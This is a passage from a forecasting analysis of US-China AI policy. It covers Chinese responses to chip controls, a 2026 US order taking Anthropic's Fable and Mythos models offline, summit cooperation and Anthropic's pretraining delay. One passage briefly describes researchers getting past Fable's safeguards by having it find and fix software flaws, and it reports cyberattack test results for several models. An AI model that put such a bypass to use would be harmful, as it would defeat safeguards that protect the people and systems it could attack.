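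The rule took effect on 19 November, the day Xi received Trump in Shenzhen. Xi had met Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng's *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (2026). AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) noted that Beijing's account of the meeting left out chip controls, rare earths and the truce.

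Five days later, China extended the suspension of its December 2024 minerals ban to 27 January 2027. The ban would otherwise have come back into force on 28 November. Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026) quotes a Chinese trade researcher who called the extension a sign of "continued goodwill". Anyone who took the threat of 17 November literally would have expected China to let the ban return, since that was its easiest countermeasure.

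The goodwill was limited, though. The new suspension lasts two months, down from a year for the previous one, and the ban will return in late January if Beijing does nothing. Beijing also never lifted a separate ban on sales to American military users. Analysts quoted in Alaska Native News' *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) thought the new date roughly matched the end of the truce, so Beijing may have chosen the shorter period simply to line up its deadlines.

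On 30 November China said that from 29 December it would require licences to export certain items related to legged robots. Xinhua's *China to impose export controls on certain legged robot-related items* (2026) gives military uses as the reason and doesn't mention the chip rule. The United States had restricted imports of advanced robotics equipment earlier in the year, and if China's controls were a reply to anything, they were at least as likely to be a reply to those restrictions as to the chip rule. The controls would resolve a question about "any new Chinese export control within 30 days" as Yes, but not a question that required the ministry to name the chip rule.

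On 1 December China's commerce ministry condemned an American government warning to businesses about new Chinese laws. Xinhua's *Chinese commerce ministry firmly opposes U.S. business advisory on China* (2026) reports harsh words about export controls but no countermeasure. As of 5 December, nineteen days after the chip rule came out, China had announced nothing that it called a response to the rule.

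### What a threat is worth

China's promise has no deadline and hardly any condition, so nobody can say China has broken it. The rule is in force, but data centres have until February to comply, so Beijing can treat almost any date as the point at which Washington "insisted". The August threat was clearer. Global Times' *China's countermeasures against US generally restrained* (2026) reported that the ministry had tied its next response to one event, new American restrictions. The November rule met that condition the day it came out.

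How far a threat should move a forecast depends on how often the same government threatens and then does nothing. In odds form, Bayes' rule is:

odds after the threat = odds before × (chance of a threat if it will retaliate ÷ chance of a threat if it won't)

Suppose a forecaster starts at 50%, or odds of 1, and the ministry issues such a statement in 95% of the cases where it goes on to retaliate and 80% of the cases where it doesn't. The statement raises the odds to 0.95 ÷ 0.80 = 1.19, or a 54% chance of retaliation. If the ministry issued one in only 20% of the cases where it didn't retaliate, the forecast would rise to 83%. The 95% and 80% figures are guesses, but 80% is probably closer to the truth than 20%, because the ministry objects to nearly everything Washington does to Chinese companies.

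More specific threats deserve more weight. On 16 January 2025 the ministry signalled that it was ready to impose further mineral controls, and it restricted five metals nineteen days later, although new tariffs had arrived in between. Some threats that looked like bluffs were carried out later. In December 2022 the South China Morning Post noted that Beijing had threatened American defence contractors a couple of times without following through. Two months later Beijing put Lockheed Martin and a unit of Raytheon on the Unreliable Entities List.

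Timing may be more informative than wording. Each time China answered a chip control or a tariff with new mineral controls between October 2023 and April 2025, it did so within three days. After the ministry issued only a statement on 17 November 2026 and three more days passed without new controls, a forecaster should have lowered the chance of a mineral ban in reply to this rule, but not too far, because China had replied more slowly in October 2025 and August 2026.

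### Base rates

Combs's timeline can't supply a base rate by itself. It starts from Chinese controls and works back to their triggers, so it tends to leave out American moves that got no reply. It is safer to start from a list of moves chosen without regard to what followed. Six of the moves tracked here since October 2022 tightened chip controls, but only five can be counted because the window for a response to the latest is still open.

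| Move | New Chinese mineral control within 30 days? |
|---|---|
| Chip controls, October 2022 | No |
| Chip controls, October 2023 | Yes, after 3 days |
| Chip controls, December 2024 | Yes, after 1 day |
| AI diffusion rule, January 2025 | Only the February controls, which answered tariffs |
| H20 block, April 2025 | No |

The base rate of retaliation is two in five, or three in five if any control counts, whatever prompted it. Adding the September 2025 subsidiaries rule would raise the stricter rate to three in six, but that rule comes to mind mainly because China retaliated.

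With a window of a year instead of 30 days, the loose count rises to five in five. This is weak evidence of a connection, because China announced mineral controls so often that almost any date would have had an announcement within a year of it. It made seven in the 829 days between July 2023 and October 2025, so a random 30-day window had roughly a one-in-four chance of containing one. The two in five counted with the 30-day window isn't far above that. The speed of those two replies is better evidence, since a random window of three or four days had only about a 3% chance of containing an announcement.

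The sample is even smaller for tariffs. The United States raised tariffs on all Chinese goods in February, March and April 2025. China retaliated each time, with new mineral controls in February and April, and with tariffs on farm goods and restrictions on American companies in March. We can't calculate a usable retaliation rate for blacklists and import bans, because nobody has a full list of the American measures. China Daily mentions actions against Chinese telecoms operators, testing laboratories, routers and submarine cables since Busan, and China seems to have delayed its response to many of them until the August package.

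Six of the seven announcements imposed or widened licence requirements. The other, in December 2024, was an outright ban, but China suspended its main clause less than a year later. A licence requirement can be mild or harsh, as with American chipmaking machines. In early 2024 Trivium China found that Beijing was still approving the applications it received. By November 2026, according to AsiaOne, rare-earth shipments were far below their level before the 2025 trade war, despite the truce.

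For the November 2026 rule, a forecaster could start at 40% and go lower, because the ministry did not retaliate in the first days, it extended the suspension of the minerals ban, and another summit is due in Miami this month. A fair estimate is a 25% chance that the ministry will announce a measure by 16 February 2027 and publicly describe it as a response to the rule. Whether the minerals ban will be back in force on that date is a separate question, with a chance of perhaps 10%, because Beijing could let the suspension lapse over tariffs or Taiwan without mentioning chips. Both estimates should rise if the truce expires on 10 January without an extension.

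## Estimating the response to restrictions on AI models

A country needs years to replace a restricted chip, but a government can restrict an AI model and reverse the decision within the same month. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter about its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, at 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026), the company had 90 minutes to take them down.

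Most commercial models run on the developer's own machines, so a government can cut off customers anywhere in the world almost at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) compares this with satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and then kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe, Russia and China all built or revived their own systems, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars, even though most of Europe was allied with the United States.

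Public weights are much harder to control. Woodward and Rogoyski cite strong encryption as a precedent, which the United States treated as a munition in the 1990s. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the software, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of its restrictions. A rival can also publish a substitute for a restricted model, whereas a chip such as the H100 can't be distributed online. Chinese developers regularly release free models that anyone with enough chips can run.

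### The rule on closed weights

In 2024 American officials debated whether to restrict open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration, part of the Commerce Department, advised against it that July and recommended watching for risks instead. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta published the best-known American open models, argued the same month that closing them wouldn't keep them from China, because models are easy to steal. The debate was largely about Chinese developers using American models. But in 2025 Chinese open models overtook American ones in downloads, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). Restricting American open weights would now do much less to keep good models from China.

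The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 required licences for the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, but did not restrict open weights. It also sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close allies kept easy access, countries under arms embargoes got almost none, and everyone else faced caps on the computing power they could import.

The caps made sense only if countries in the middle tier would accept them instead of buying from China. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, warned in February 2025 that these countries would turn to Chinese suppliers. The licences for weights depended on another forecast, that China wouldn't soon have open models as good as the closed ones Washington was restricting.

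The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, so neither side's forecasts could be scored. Critics can't count the later popularity of Chinese models as a success, because it came without the rule. If anything, it is evidence about the other half of the conditional pair, what would happen without the rule. Chinese models gained a great deal of ground even though Washington did not impose the rule's limits on the middle tier.

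### Eighteen days in June

The June 2026 directive covered only foreign nationals, but Americans lost access too. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time.

The government acted after Amazon researchers found a way around Fable's safeguards. The method, as Anthropic described it, was essentially to ask the model to read a piece of software and fix its flaws. Anthropic later tested other models on the same task and found that several weaker ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese developer Moonshot, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic stood to benefit from that result, but if it is right, withholding Fable couldn't deny China the ability that had alarmed the government.

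Fable returned to users worldwide on 1 July, the day after Commerce lifted the order. In exchange, Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also flags harmless coding requests more often. It also promised the government earlier access to new models.

### Scoring the forecasts of Fable's return

How long a restriction lasts matters for forecasting the response, because few customers will rebuild their software around a Chinese model if they expect the American one back in a fortnight. FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasting, published the most detailed forecasts of when Fable would return. FutureSearch's *How the US vs. Anthropic Standoff on Claude Fable Ended* (2026) gives four possible reasons for the order and a separate forecast for each. These are its figures from 23 June:

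| Assumed reason for the order | Probability of that reason | Median date of return for Americans | Chance of a negotiated compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest mistake | 10% | 3 July | 45% |
| The model is dangerous in anyone's hands | 8% | 18 September | 49% |
| A real risk of hostile foreign access | 30% | 9 July | 54% |
| Political pressure on Anthropic | 52% | 9 July | 49% |

Weighting each row by its probability gives the overall chance of a compromise:

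(0.10 × 45%) + (0.08 × 49%) + (0.30 × 54%) + (0.52 × 49%) = 50%.

We still don't know which reason was true, so we can't tell which row to score, but we can score the combined forecasts and two forecasts from prediction markets. The market odds come from Octagon AI (2026) and CryptoSlate's *Will the US government rescind its ban on all foreign use* (2026).

| Forecast | Date made | Probability | Outcome | Brier score |
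|---|---|---|---|---|
| Market: Fable returns before 20 June | 14 June | 79% | No | 0.62 |
| Market: US lifts the ban on foreign use by 30 June | 16 June | 49% | Yes | 0.26 |
| FutureSearch: Fable returns for Americans by 1 July | 23 June | 29% | Yes | 0.50 |
| FutureSearch: Fable returns for foreign customers by 1 July | 23 June | 5% | Yes | 0.90 |

A forecast of 50% every time would have scored 0.25 on each question, better than all four forecasts. All four concern one event, so they are little evidence of anyone's general skill. The wording of a question also made a large difference to the score. On 14 June the market also gave an 80% chance that Fable would return "before" 1 July. Fable returned on 1 July, so that forecast scores 0.64, but it would have scored 0.04 if the question had said "by".

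FutureSearch did better on the date. Its published medians were 12 July, then 7 July, then 9 July, which were eleven, six and eight days too late. A simpler forecast that FutureSearch (2026) made on 20 June, without splitting the question by cause, had a median of 2 July, one day too late. FutureSearch noticed that the two methods disagreed and favoured the more elaborate one.

FutureSearch's main error was about foreign customers. It expected them to wait months longer than Americans, and the author was somewhat reassured that Americans regained access first in all four scenarios. But every scenario assumed that Anthropic, which was due to start verifying users' identities around 8 July, could then readmit Americans while the ban on foreigners stayed in place. Commerce lifted the whole order before that happened. Because the scenarios all relied on this assumption, their agreement gave little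 reason for more confidence in the forecast.

FutureSearch counts its 50% forecast of a compromise as a success, which is generous. In June it had described a compromise as Americans regaining access under a verification scheme while foreign access stayed limited or returned in phases. The outcome was arguably closer to a "fast restore", in which the government backs off for little in return. FutureSearch had given that 27%, a government victory 11% and a stalemate 12%. Its Brier score is 0.35 if the outcome was a compromise and 0.81 if it was a fast restore, while equal odds on all four outcomes would have scored 0.75.

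FutureSearch also gave a 12% chance that another leading developer would receive a comparable order against a released model by the end of 2026. Sobhan reported that within days Washington had asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. This doesn't count as a comparable order, because it was a request and concerned a new release rather than a model already in use. Still, anyone who used the 12% to judge whether the government would restrict other companies' models would have been badly misled.

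### How allies and China responded

Allied politicians reacted within days. French President Emmanuel Macron warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Gabriel Attal, a candidate to succeed Macron, compared the shutdown to Iran's blockade of the Strait of Hormuz, according to AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe*.

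American critics predicted that customers would turn to Chinese AI. Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* quotes Niels Provos, a former security lead at Google, who thought the order was pushing companies around the world towards cheap Chinese open-weight models. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* includes a similar warning about countries. Neither prediction includes a date or a number. At least one ally also wanted closer ties with Anthropic. Austria's digital minister, Alexander Pröll, urged the European Union to explore bringing the company to Europe.

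*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes faster responses. The Chinese developer Z.ai released its GLM-5.2 model the day after the order, under a licence that lets anyone use it. A day later, Rio de Janeiro's city government published a model built on Alibaba's Qwen, and the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model as free of export-control risk. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that "none of this was coincidence". That may be true of the advertising, but leading models take much longer than a day or two to train. At most, the order changed how these developers marketed their models and perhaps which day they released them.

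The Chinese government moved more slowly, and in a direction the critics hadn't predicted. In July, The Next Web's *China weighs curbing overseas access to its top AI models* described commerce ministry meetings with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about keeping China's best models, including open-weight ones, from foreigners. On 16 October the ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying some models abroad but exempt access through an API, the usual way for programs to send requests to a model over the internet. Washington had restricted API access in June.

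It is hard to say how much of this was a response to the United States. The draft is part of a wider revision that also covers biomedicine and solar power, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) presents it as routine and aimed at no particular country. Chinese legal scholars were also already proposing limits on the most capable open models before June.

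### Limits set by the companies

American developers had been restricting Chinese users for years. OpenAI cut off access from China in July 2024, and Chinese developers quickly offered its former customers deals to switch. In September 2025 Anthropic barred Chinese-controlled companies, wherever they operate.

Neither policy kept determined users out. MacCarthy (2026) reports in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that American models remained popular with Chinese researchers and company experts, who reached them through intermediaries abroad while the Chinese authorities tolerated this. More recently, the authorities told users to uninstall Anthropic's models, citing security flaws. If they enforce that instruction, they may keep Chinese users away from American models more effectively than the American companies did. They had already treated Nvidia's H20 chip similarly.

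The companies also want to prevent distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Distillation requires a large number of answers but not the weights, so the intermediaries who get around a ban on Chinese users can also help someone copy a model. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions a single-source report that the June order was prompted partly by officials' worry that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might distil it. FutureSearch put the chance that such a group had obtained meaningful access at 21%, but no one can score that forecast without a public investigation.

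At the end of November, Tao relayed a CNBC report that limits on chips and distillation together could widen the American lead through 2027. If the lead widens, it will be hard to tell how much the limits on distillation contributed.

### Whether restrictions strengthen Chinese open models

People who make this claim often treat restrictions on chips and restrictions on models as the same thing, but the evidence is better for chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) counted how often developers "forked" open language-model projects, meaning they made their own copies to modify. Around major American policy moves, weekly forks per project rose by 0.143 among Chinese developers (roughly one extra copy every seven weeks) and by 0.012 among Americans (roughly one every year and a half). The gap was widest around controls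 that directly limited computing power.

A plausible explanation for the pattern is that a developer short of chips gains more from letting outsiders improve its model, and that Chinese chipmakers can adapt their products to a model whose weights they have. But Jin and colleagues show only a correlation. It could reflect a selection effect, since Washington may tighten controls when Chinese AI is already doing well.

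Chinese companies had other reasons to publish weights. Z.ai kept its flagship model closed in 2024. Cheung and Wang quote its product director, Li Zixuan, as saying that the company's leaders changed their minds after seeing the fame DeepSeek won by publishing R1. Li added that American customers wouldn't trust a Chinese company's API, so Z.ai had to publish its weights to sell there at all. ByteDance and Alibaba have kept important models closed even though they face the same chip controls.

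For restrictions on models, the main evidence is Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July, 34 days after the order against Anthropic. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July. The company normally takes about six months between major models, so work on K3 probably began around the start of the year. Moonshot could still have decided after the order to publish K3's weights, but it had already moved towards open releases with earlier models.

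K3 wasn't a full substitute for what Washington had withheld, either. Woodward and Rogoyski summarise tests by British and American government institutes on 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software. K3 never took complete control by running its own code, while the best closed models did so with about 20 of the flaws. On a simulated company network, K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the strongest closed models finished it in six or seven. The testers had switched off some of the closed models' safeguards, so the gap would be smaller in ordinary use.

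Usage figures are the most direct test, but they are hard to interpret because Chinese models' share was already rising before June. Graylin and Rosenwasser report that Chinese open models went from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. That is a gain of roughly 3.3 percentage points a month over about 18 months. At that rate, the share would have risen two points during the eighteen days of the restriction even if the Commerce Department had not acted. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a report by Congress's advisory commission on China, warned in March that American developers might lose the worldwide competition for users.

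Chip controls probably pushed Chinese developers towards open models, though how much is unknown. The June order may have given foreign governments a reason to keep a Chinese model in reserve, but there is almost no evidence that it made the Chinese models better.

### Forecasting the next restriction

Washington has imposed two export controls on AI models and dropped both within about four months. A base rate of two out of two would imply that it will certainly drop the next one as well, which is too confident. Laplace's rule of succession is a common correction for small samples. It adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure:

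(2 + 1) ÷ (2 + 2) = 75%.

That is a reasonable starting point for the chance that a new control on a model will last less than four months. The estimate should be lower if the control covers only unreleased models, because fewer angry customers would ask the government to lift it.

A forecasting question about customers switching to Chinese models has to allow for the existing trend. If a restriction lasts three months, a rise of ten percentage points in the Chinese share on OpenRouter would only match the pace before the restriction, so the threshold should be higher, perhaps fifteen points. A forecaster might give that a 20% chance, because the share can't keep rising so quickly for long and most organisations will probably wait before replacing a model they already use.

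The most useful question to forecast about Beijing's response is whether China will require a licence or security review before developers publish the weights of some models. The October draft and the July meetings suggest that it may, and the exemption for APIs would let Chinese companies keep selling access abroad. But publishing weights helps China's chipmakers and attracts foreign users. We estimate a 35% chance of such a rule by the end of 2027. The rule would let Beijing at least withhold the next version of a model from foreign customers who switched to Chinese models because Washington could cut off their access to American ones.

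## Estimating whether the rival will cooperate

"China will cooperate" could mean that China will attend talks about AI, sign a statement, open a channel for regular contact, accept a limit on what it does, or comply with that limit. A forecaster should ask about each separately, because a rival that attends may sign nothing, and one that signs may never open the hotline it promised or keep to the limit it accepted.

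The combined probability falls quickly. Suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that the rival attends, a 70% chance that it signs something if it attends, a 50% chance that the text contains a specific limit if it signs, and a 60% chance that it complies with such a limit. The chance of a limit that works is then

0.95 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 20%,

although no single step is less likely than a coin toss.

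### Who signed at the four summits

The international AI summits give the longest record of attending and signing. The table covers each summit's main statement.

| Summit | China | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | Signed (host) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Attended the ministers' meeting but didn't sign | Signed | Signed (co-host) |
| Paris, February 2025 | Signed | Attended but refused to sign | Attended but refused to sign |
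| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Before the Bletchley summit, the main doubt was whether China would come. A week beforehand Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, still wouldn't guarantee that it would. China sent a vice-minister, who signed a declaration that advanced AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The declaration committed nobody to anything specific. On the second day, Britain, the United States and several of their allies, but not China, agreed with leading AI companies that governments should help test new models before release.

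China signed at Bletchley but not in Seoul, where 27 other countries and the European Union did, so a forecaster who extrapolated from Bletchley would have been wrong. The Seoul text was more specific, since it promised work on thresholds for severe risk, and that may have deterred China, though this is only one case. Zhipu, the Chinese developer now called Z.ai, did sign a separate set of company commitments in Seoul. When government AI testing institutes formed an international network later that year, China wasn't among its ten members.

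At the Paris summit, France's allies were harder to predict than its rival. About 60 countries signed the statement, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. The American refusal wasn't a great surprise, because President Trump had taken office three weeks earlier and immediately revoked President Biden's main order on AI safety. Britain's refusal was a surprise, because Britain had started the series of summits and signed both earlier statements. Its government complained that the Paris text was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security.

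Suppose someone had given China, the rival, a 70% chance of signing in Paris and Britain, the ally, a 90% chance. Because China signed and Britain didn't, the forecast for China would have had a Brier score of 0.09 and the forecast for Britain 0.81.

The United States signed the New Delhi summit text, along with China, Britain and more than 80 other countries. After its refusal in Paris, another refusal would have been a natural forecast, especially once a White House adviser had told the New Delhi summit that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. But the text was voluntary and very general, so signing it didn't contradict what the adviser had said.

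Most public expectations about the summits were remarks like Sunak's, with no probability attached. A simple rule that can stand in for them is that each country will do what it did last time. From Seoul onwards, that rule is right once in three attempts for each of China, the United States and Britain. So over the whole series, the allies were about as hard to predict as the rival. A forecaster would have done better to ask how much the new text demanded and whether a country had changed its government since the last summit.

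### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Days before Biden met Xi in California in November 2023, the South China Morning Post reported that they would pledge to keep AI out of the control of nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons. They agreed only to hold talks. Officials met in Geneva the following May without making a joint technical commitment, and the two leaders did not affirm human control of nuclear weapons until November 2024. The newspaper's sources were right about the nuclear part but a year early, and nothing on autonomous weapons followed. Both governments gave up very little by making the nuclear statement, since neither seems to have wanted a computer to decide on a nuclear launch.

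The next attempt went similarly. Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In July, China's foreign ministry offered to implement the "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI (Global Times, *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders' AI consensus*, 2026). A forecaster who counted that consensus as an agreement would have overestimated the two sides' cooperation, because there was no text to implement.

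Expectations were higher for the September summit in Washington. CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026) described the preparatory talks as groundwork for possible agreements on AI and trade. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and scheduled a dialogue for November, but made no major breakthroughs. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) noted that the leaders left their dispute over technology competition unresolved.

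Trump was more reluctant than Xi to accept rules on AI. At the September meeting he said he didn't want to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve the American lead, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). In Shenzhen in November he again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for human control of AI (Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). An American official forecasting whether China will accept a limit should first ask whether the US would offer one. It's also much easier for Xi to call for cooperation if he expects Trump to turn it down.

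Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, made the most specific prediction for Shenzhen. On 10 November he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgement in command. Ten days later he announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, which goes well beyond nuclear weapons. But his account, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), mentions no exchange of testing methods. So his prediction was about half right, and he was forecasting the result of talks he was taking part in.

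It is hard to tell whether the November dialogue took place. Bessent's account doesn't mention a session, and on 24 November a caption in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (Abiri, 2026) still described the next dialogue as scheduled for that month.

A forecasting question about "the first US-China AI dialogue" could resolve to any of three dates. China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue in September, during trade talks (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, 2026). In mid-November, Stan (2026), in *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs*, expected the first dialogue on AI safety that week. Both leave out the 2024 talks in Geneva.

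In September, the two governments agreed to open a channel before deciding what they would use it for. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to Chinese state television, lists three topics on the planned agenda in *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*: what counts as a major risk, how to report AI incidents, and how to involve more countries. For the incident channel alone, officials still had to settle which incidents to report, how quickly, with what information, and what happens if one side fails to report. People close to the Chinese negotiators told the account that there had been too little time for such details in September.

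### Forecasts with numbers

Forecasters did well on one question that required only an announcement. Good Judgment Open's *When will the US and China next sign or announce any agreement* (2025) asked 25 people about the next agreement on tariffs or export controls. They gave these probabilities:

| Date of the next agreement | Probability |
|---|---|
| Before 25 July 2025 (happened) | 51% |
| 25 July to 18 September | 35% |
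| 19 September to 13 November | 11% |
| 14 November or later | 3% |

The Brier score is 0.49² + 0.35² + 0.11² + 0.03² = 0.38, about half the 0.75 for equal odds. The ranked probability score is 0.26, compared with 0.88 for equal odds.

The threshold was low, though, because any joint statement counted. The two governments had issued one less than three weeks before the question opened, and they issued the next twelve days after it opened. An agreement that both sides ignored would also have counted. The result is good evidence that forecasters can predict when two governments in the middle of trade talks will announce something, but it is very little evidence that they can predict AI treaties.

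Metaculus forecasters were much more doubtful about those. They gave a 1% chance that the United States and China would both be party to an AI treaty before 2025, which did not happen, and the 20% chance mentioned earlier that both would be before 2030. As of October 2024, they gave a 30% chance before 2035 and 37% before 2040.

Dividing each increase by the chance that there is still no treaty gives the probability for each period:

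- 2025 to 2029: (20 − 1) ÷ 99 = 19%
- 2030 to 2034: (30 − 20) ÷ 80 = 13%
- 2035 to 2039: (37 − 30) ÷ 70 = 10%

Metaculus forecasters thus thought a treaty was most likely in the 2020s and less likely in each later period. One could defend that if a treaty makes sense only before AI becomes very powerful. It could also mean that few people thought hard about 2040. (The 1% and 5% treaty forecasts in the TikTok pair were for a much shorter period.)

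A smaller commitment also looked unlikely. Manifold's *US-China Track 1 AI dialogue commits to shared AI safety benchmark* resolves yes if a joint document commits both countries to a specific set of tests by the end of 2027. The page displays 25%, but the estimate in the machine-written analysis below it is 7%. The 25% is probably less informative, because the market had attracted little or no trading. The analysis dates from April 2026, before any of that year's Trump-Xi meetings. The incident channel might justify raising 7% to 10%, but it doesn't justify much more, because the criteria exclude vague promises and even agreements to recognise each other's tests.

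### Whether companies follow each other

Companies have imitated one another's safety policies fairly quickly. Anthropic published a framework in September 2023 that tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities. OpenAI published its own version that December, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024. Anthropic had hoped other companies would imitate it, but they also had other reasons to publish. The British government had asked companies to publish their safety policies before the Bletchley summit, and outside evaluators were encouraging all of them to adopt similar frameworks.

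The Seoul commitments give a rough estimate of how often companies follow through on AI commitments. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu, promised to publish a framework before the Paris summit, and four more joined later. By the spring of 2025, twelve of the twenty had published one, but none of the Chinese signatories had. So about 60% of the signatories took the next step, which was only to publish a document.

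Some of the documents also allow a company to relax its requirements if a competitor doesn't adopt similar ones. Under its April 2025 version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, and it would announce the adjustment. Anthropic had a similar clause, and in February 2026 it dropped its promise to pause on its own if its safeguards fell behind.

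These clauses make a framework less useful for forecasting what the company will do under pressure, because a forecaster first has to estimate what the competitor will do, and the competitor may have a clause of its own. But a company that weakens its promise may still act cautiously. Anthropic delayed a model nine months after it gave up its promise.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Amodei wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. The delay could continue past January if progress is too slow (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*).

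*Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that Amodei wants other companies to do the same. This is a request, not a prediction. Amodei also called for a law that would make every leading developer wait before using a new model to improve the next one, which suggests he has limited confidence that competitors will slow down voluntarily. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) connects the announcement to a September essay in which Amodei had already called for a slowdown.

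The essay does include an estimate of how much ground Anthropic could lose by delaying. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. If nobody followed, Anthropic could lose nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of its lead over Chinese models.

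OpenAI had already expressed some sympathy for slowing down. In July, employees of several AI companies signed a letter arguing that society "may need the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). OpenAI replied that the world may need to pace AI progress at some point, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". But wanting to pace is closer to signing a statement than to accepting a limit. By 5 December no competitor appeared to have announced a matching delay.

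Five days is too short to judge. A better question is whether OpenAI, Google, Meta or SpaceX will announce by the end of March 2027 that it has delayed a pretraining run by at least four weeks for safety or security reasons. We put the probability at 5%. Companies rarely disclose when a run was supposed to start, so a competitor could match the delay without anyone outside the company knowing.

### How six weeks becomes two or three days

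The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. The group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026), so it isn't neutral. Its estimate makes Anthropic's step look small, which helps the case for a much longer slowdown.

The figure comes from a computer model of AI progress. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explains how the model dates one milestone, an AI so good at coding that the leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The model estimates how much "effective compute" reaching that milestone requires, meaning computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms.

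To find the requirement, the forecasters prefer to start from how much AI already speeds up engineers. They subtract 1 from this speed-up, estimate how long the remainder takes to double, and extrapolate. If engineers now worked 1.5 times as fast with AI, the remainder would be 0.5. After two doublings it would be 2, so engineers would work three times as fast. Other versions use AI companies' revenue or the length of the coding tasks AI can finish.

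To judge a policy, the group compares when milestones arrive with and without it. The results vary widely, so the group reports medians. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, made this comparison for the six-week delay and the waiting periods Amodei proposed. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model to calculate the delay to superintelligence.

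| Restriction | Milestone | Median postponement |
|---|---|---|
| One six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60–90-day wait after every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
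| 60–90-day wait after every new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
| 60-day wait after every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |

The pretraining delay has so little effect mainly because Anthropic's research continues. Gould and Bostock write that during a waiting period, researchers keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse than the new one. The same is probably true during a pretraining delay. The delay also happens only once, whereas a waiting period applies to each new model, so the time lost to waiting periods accumulates.

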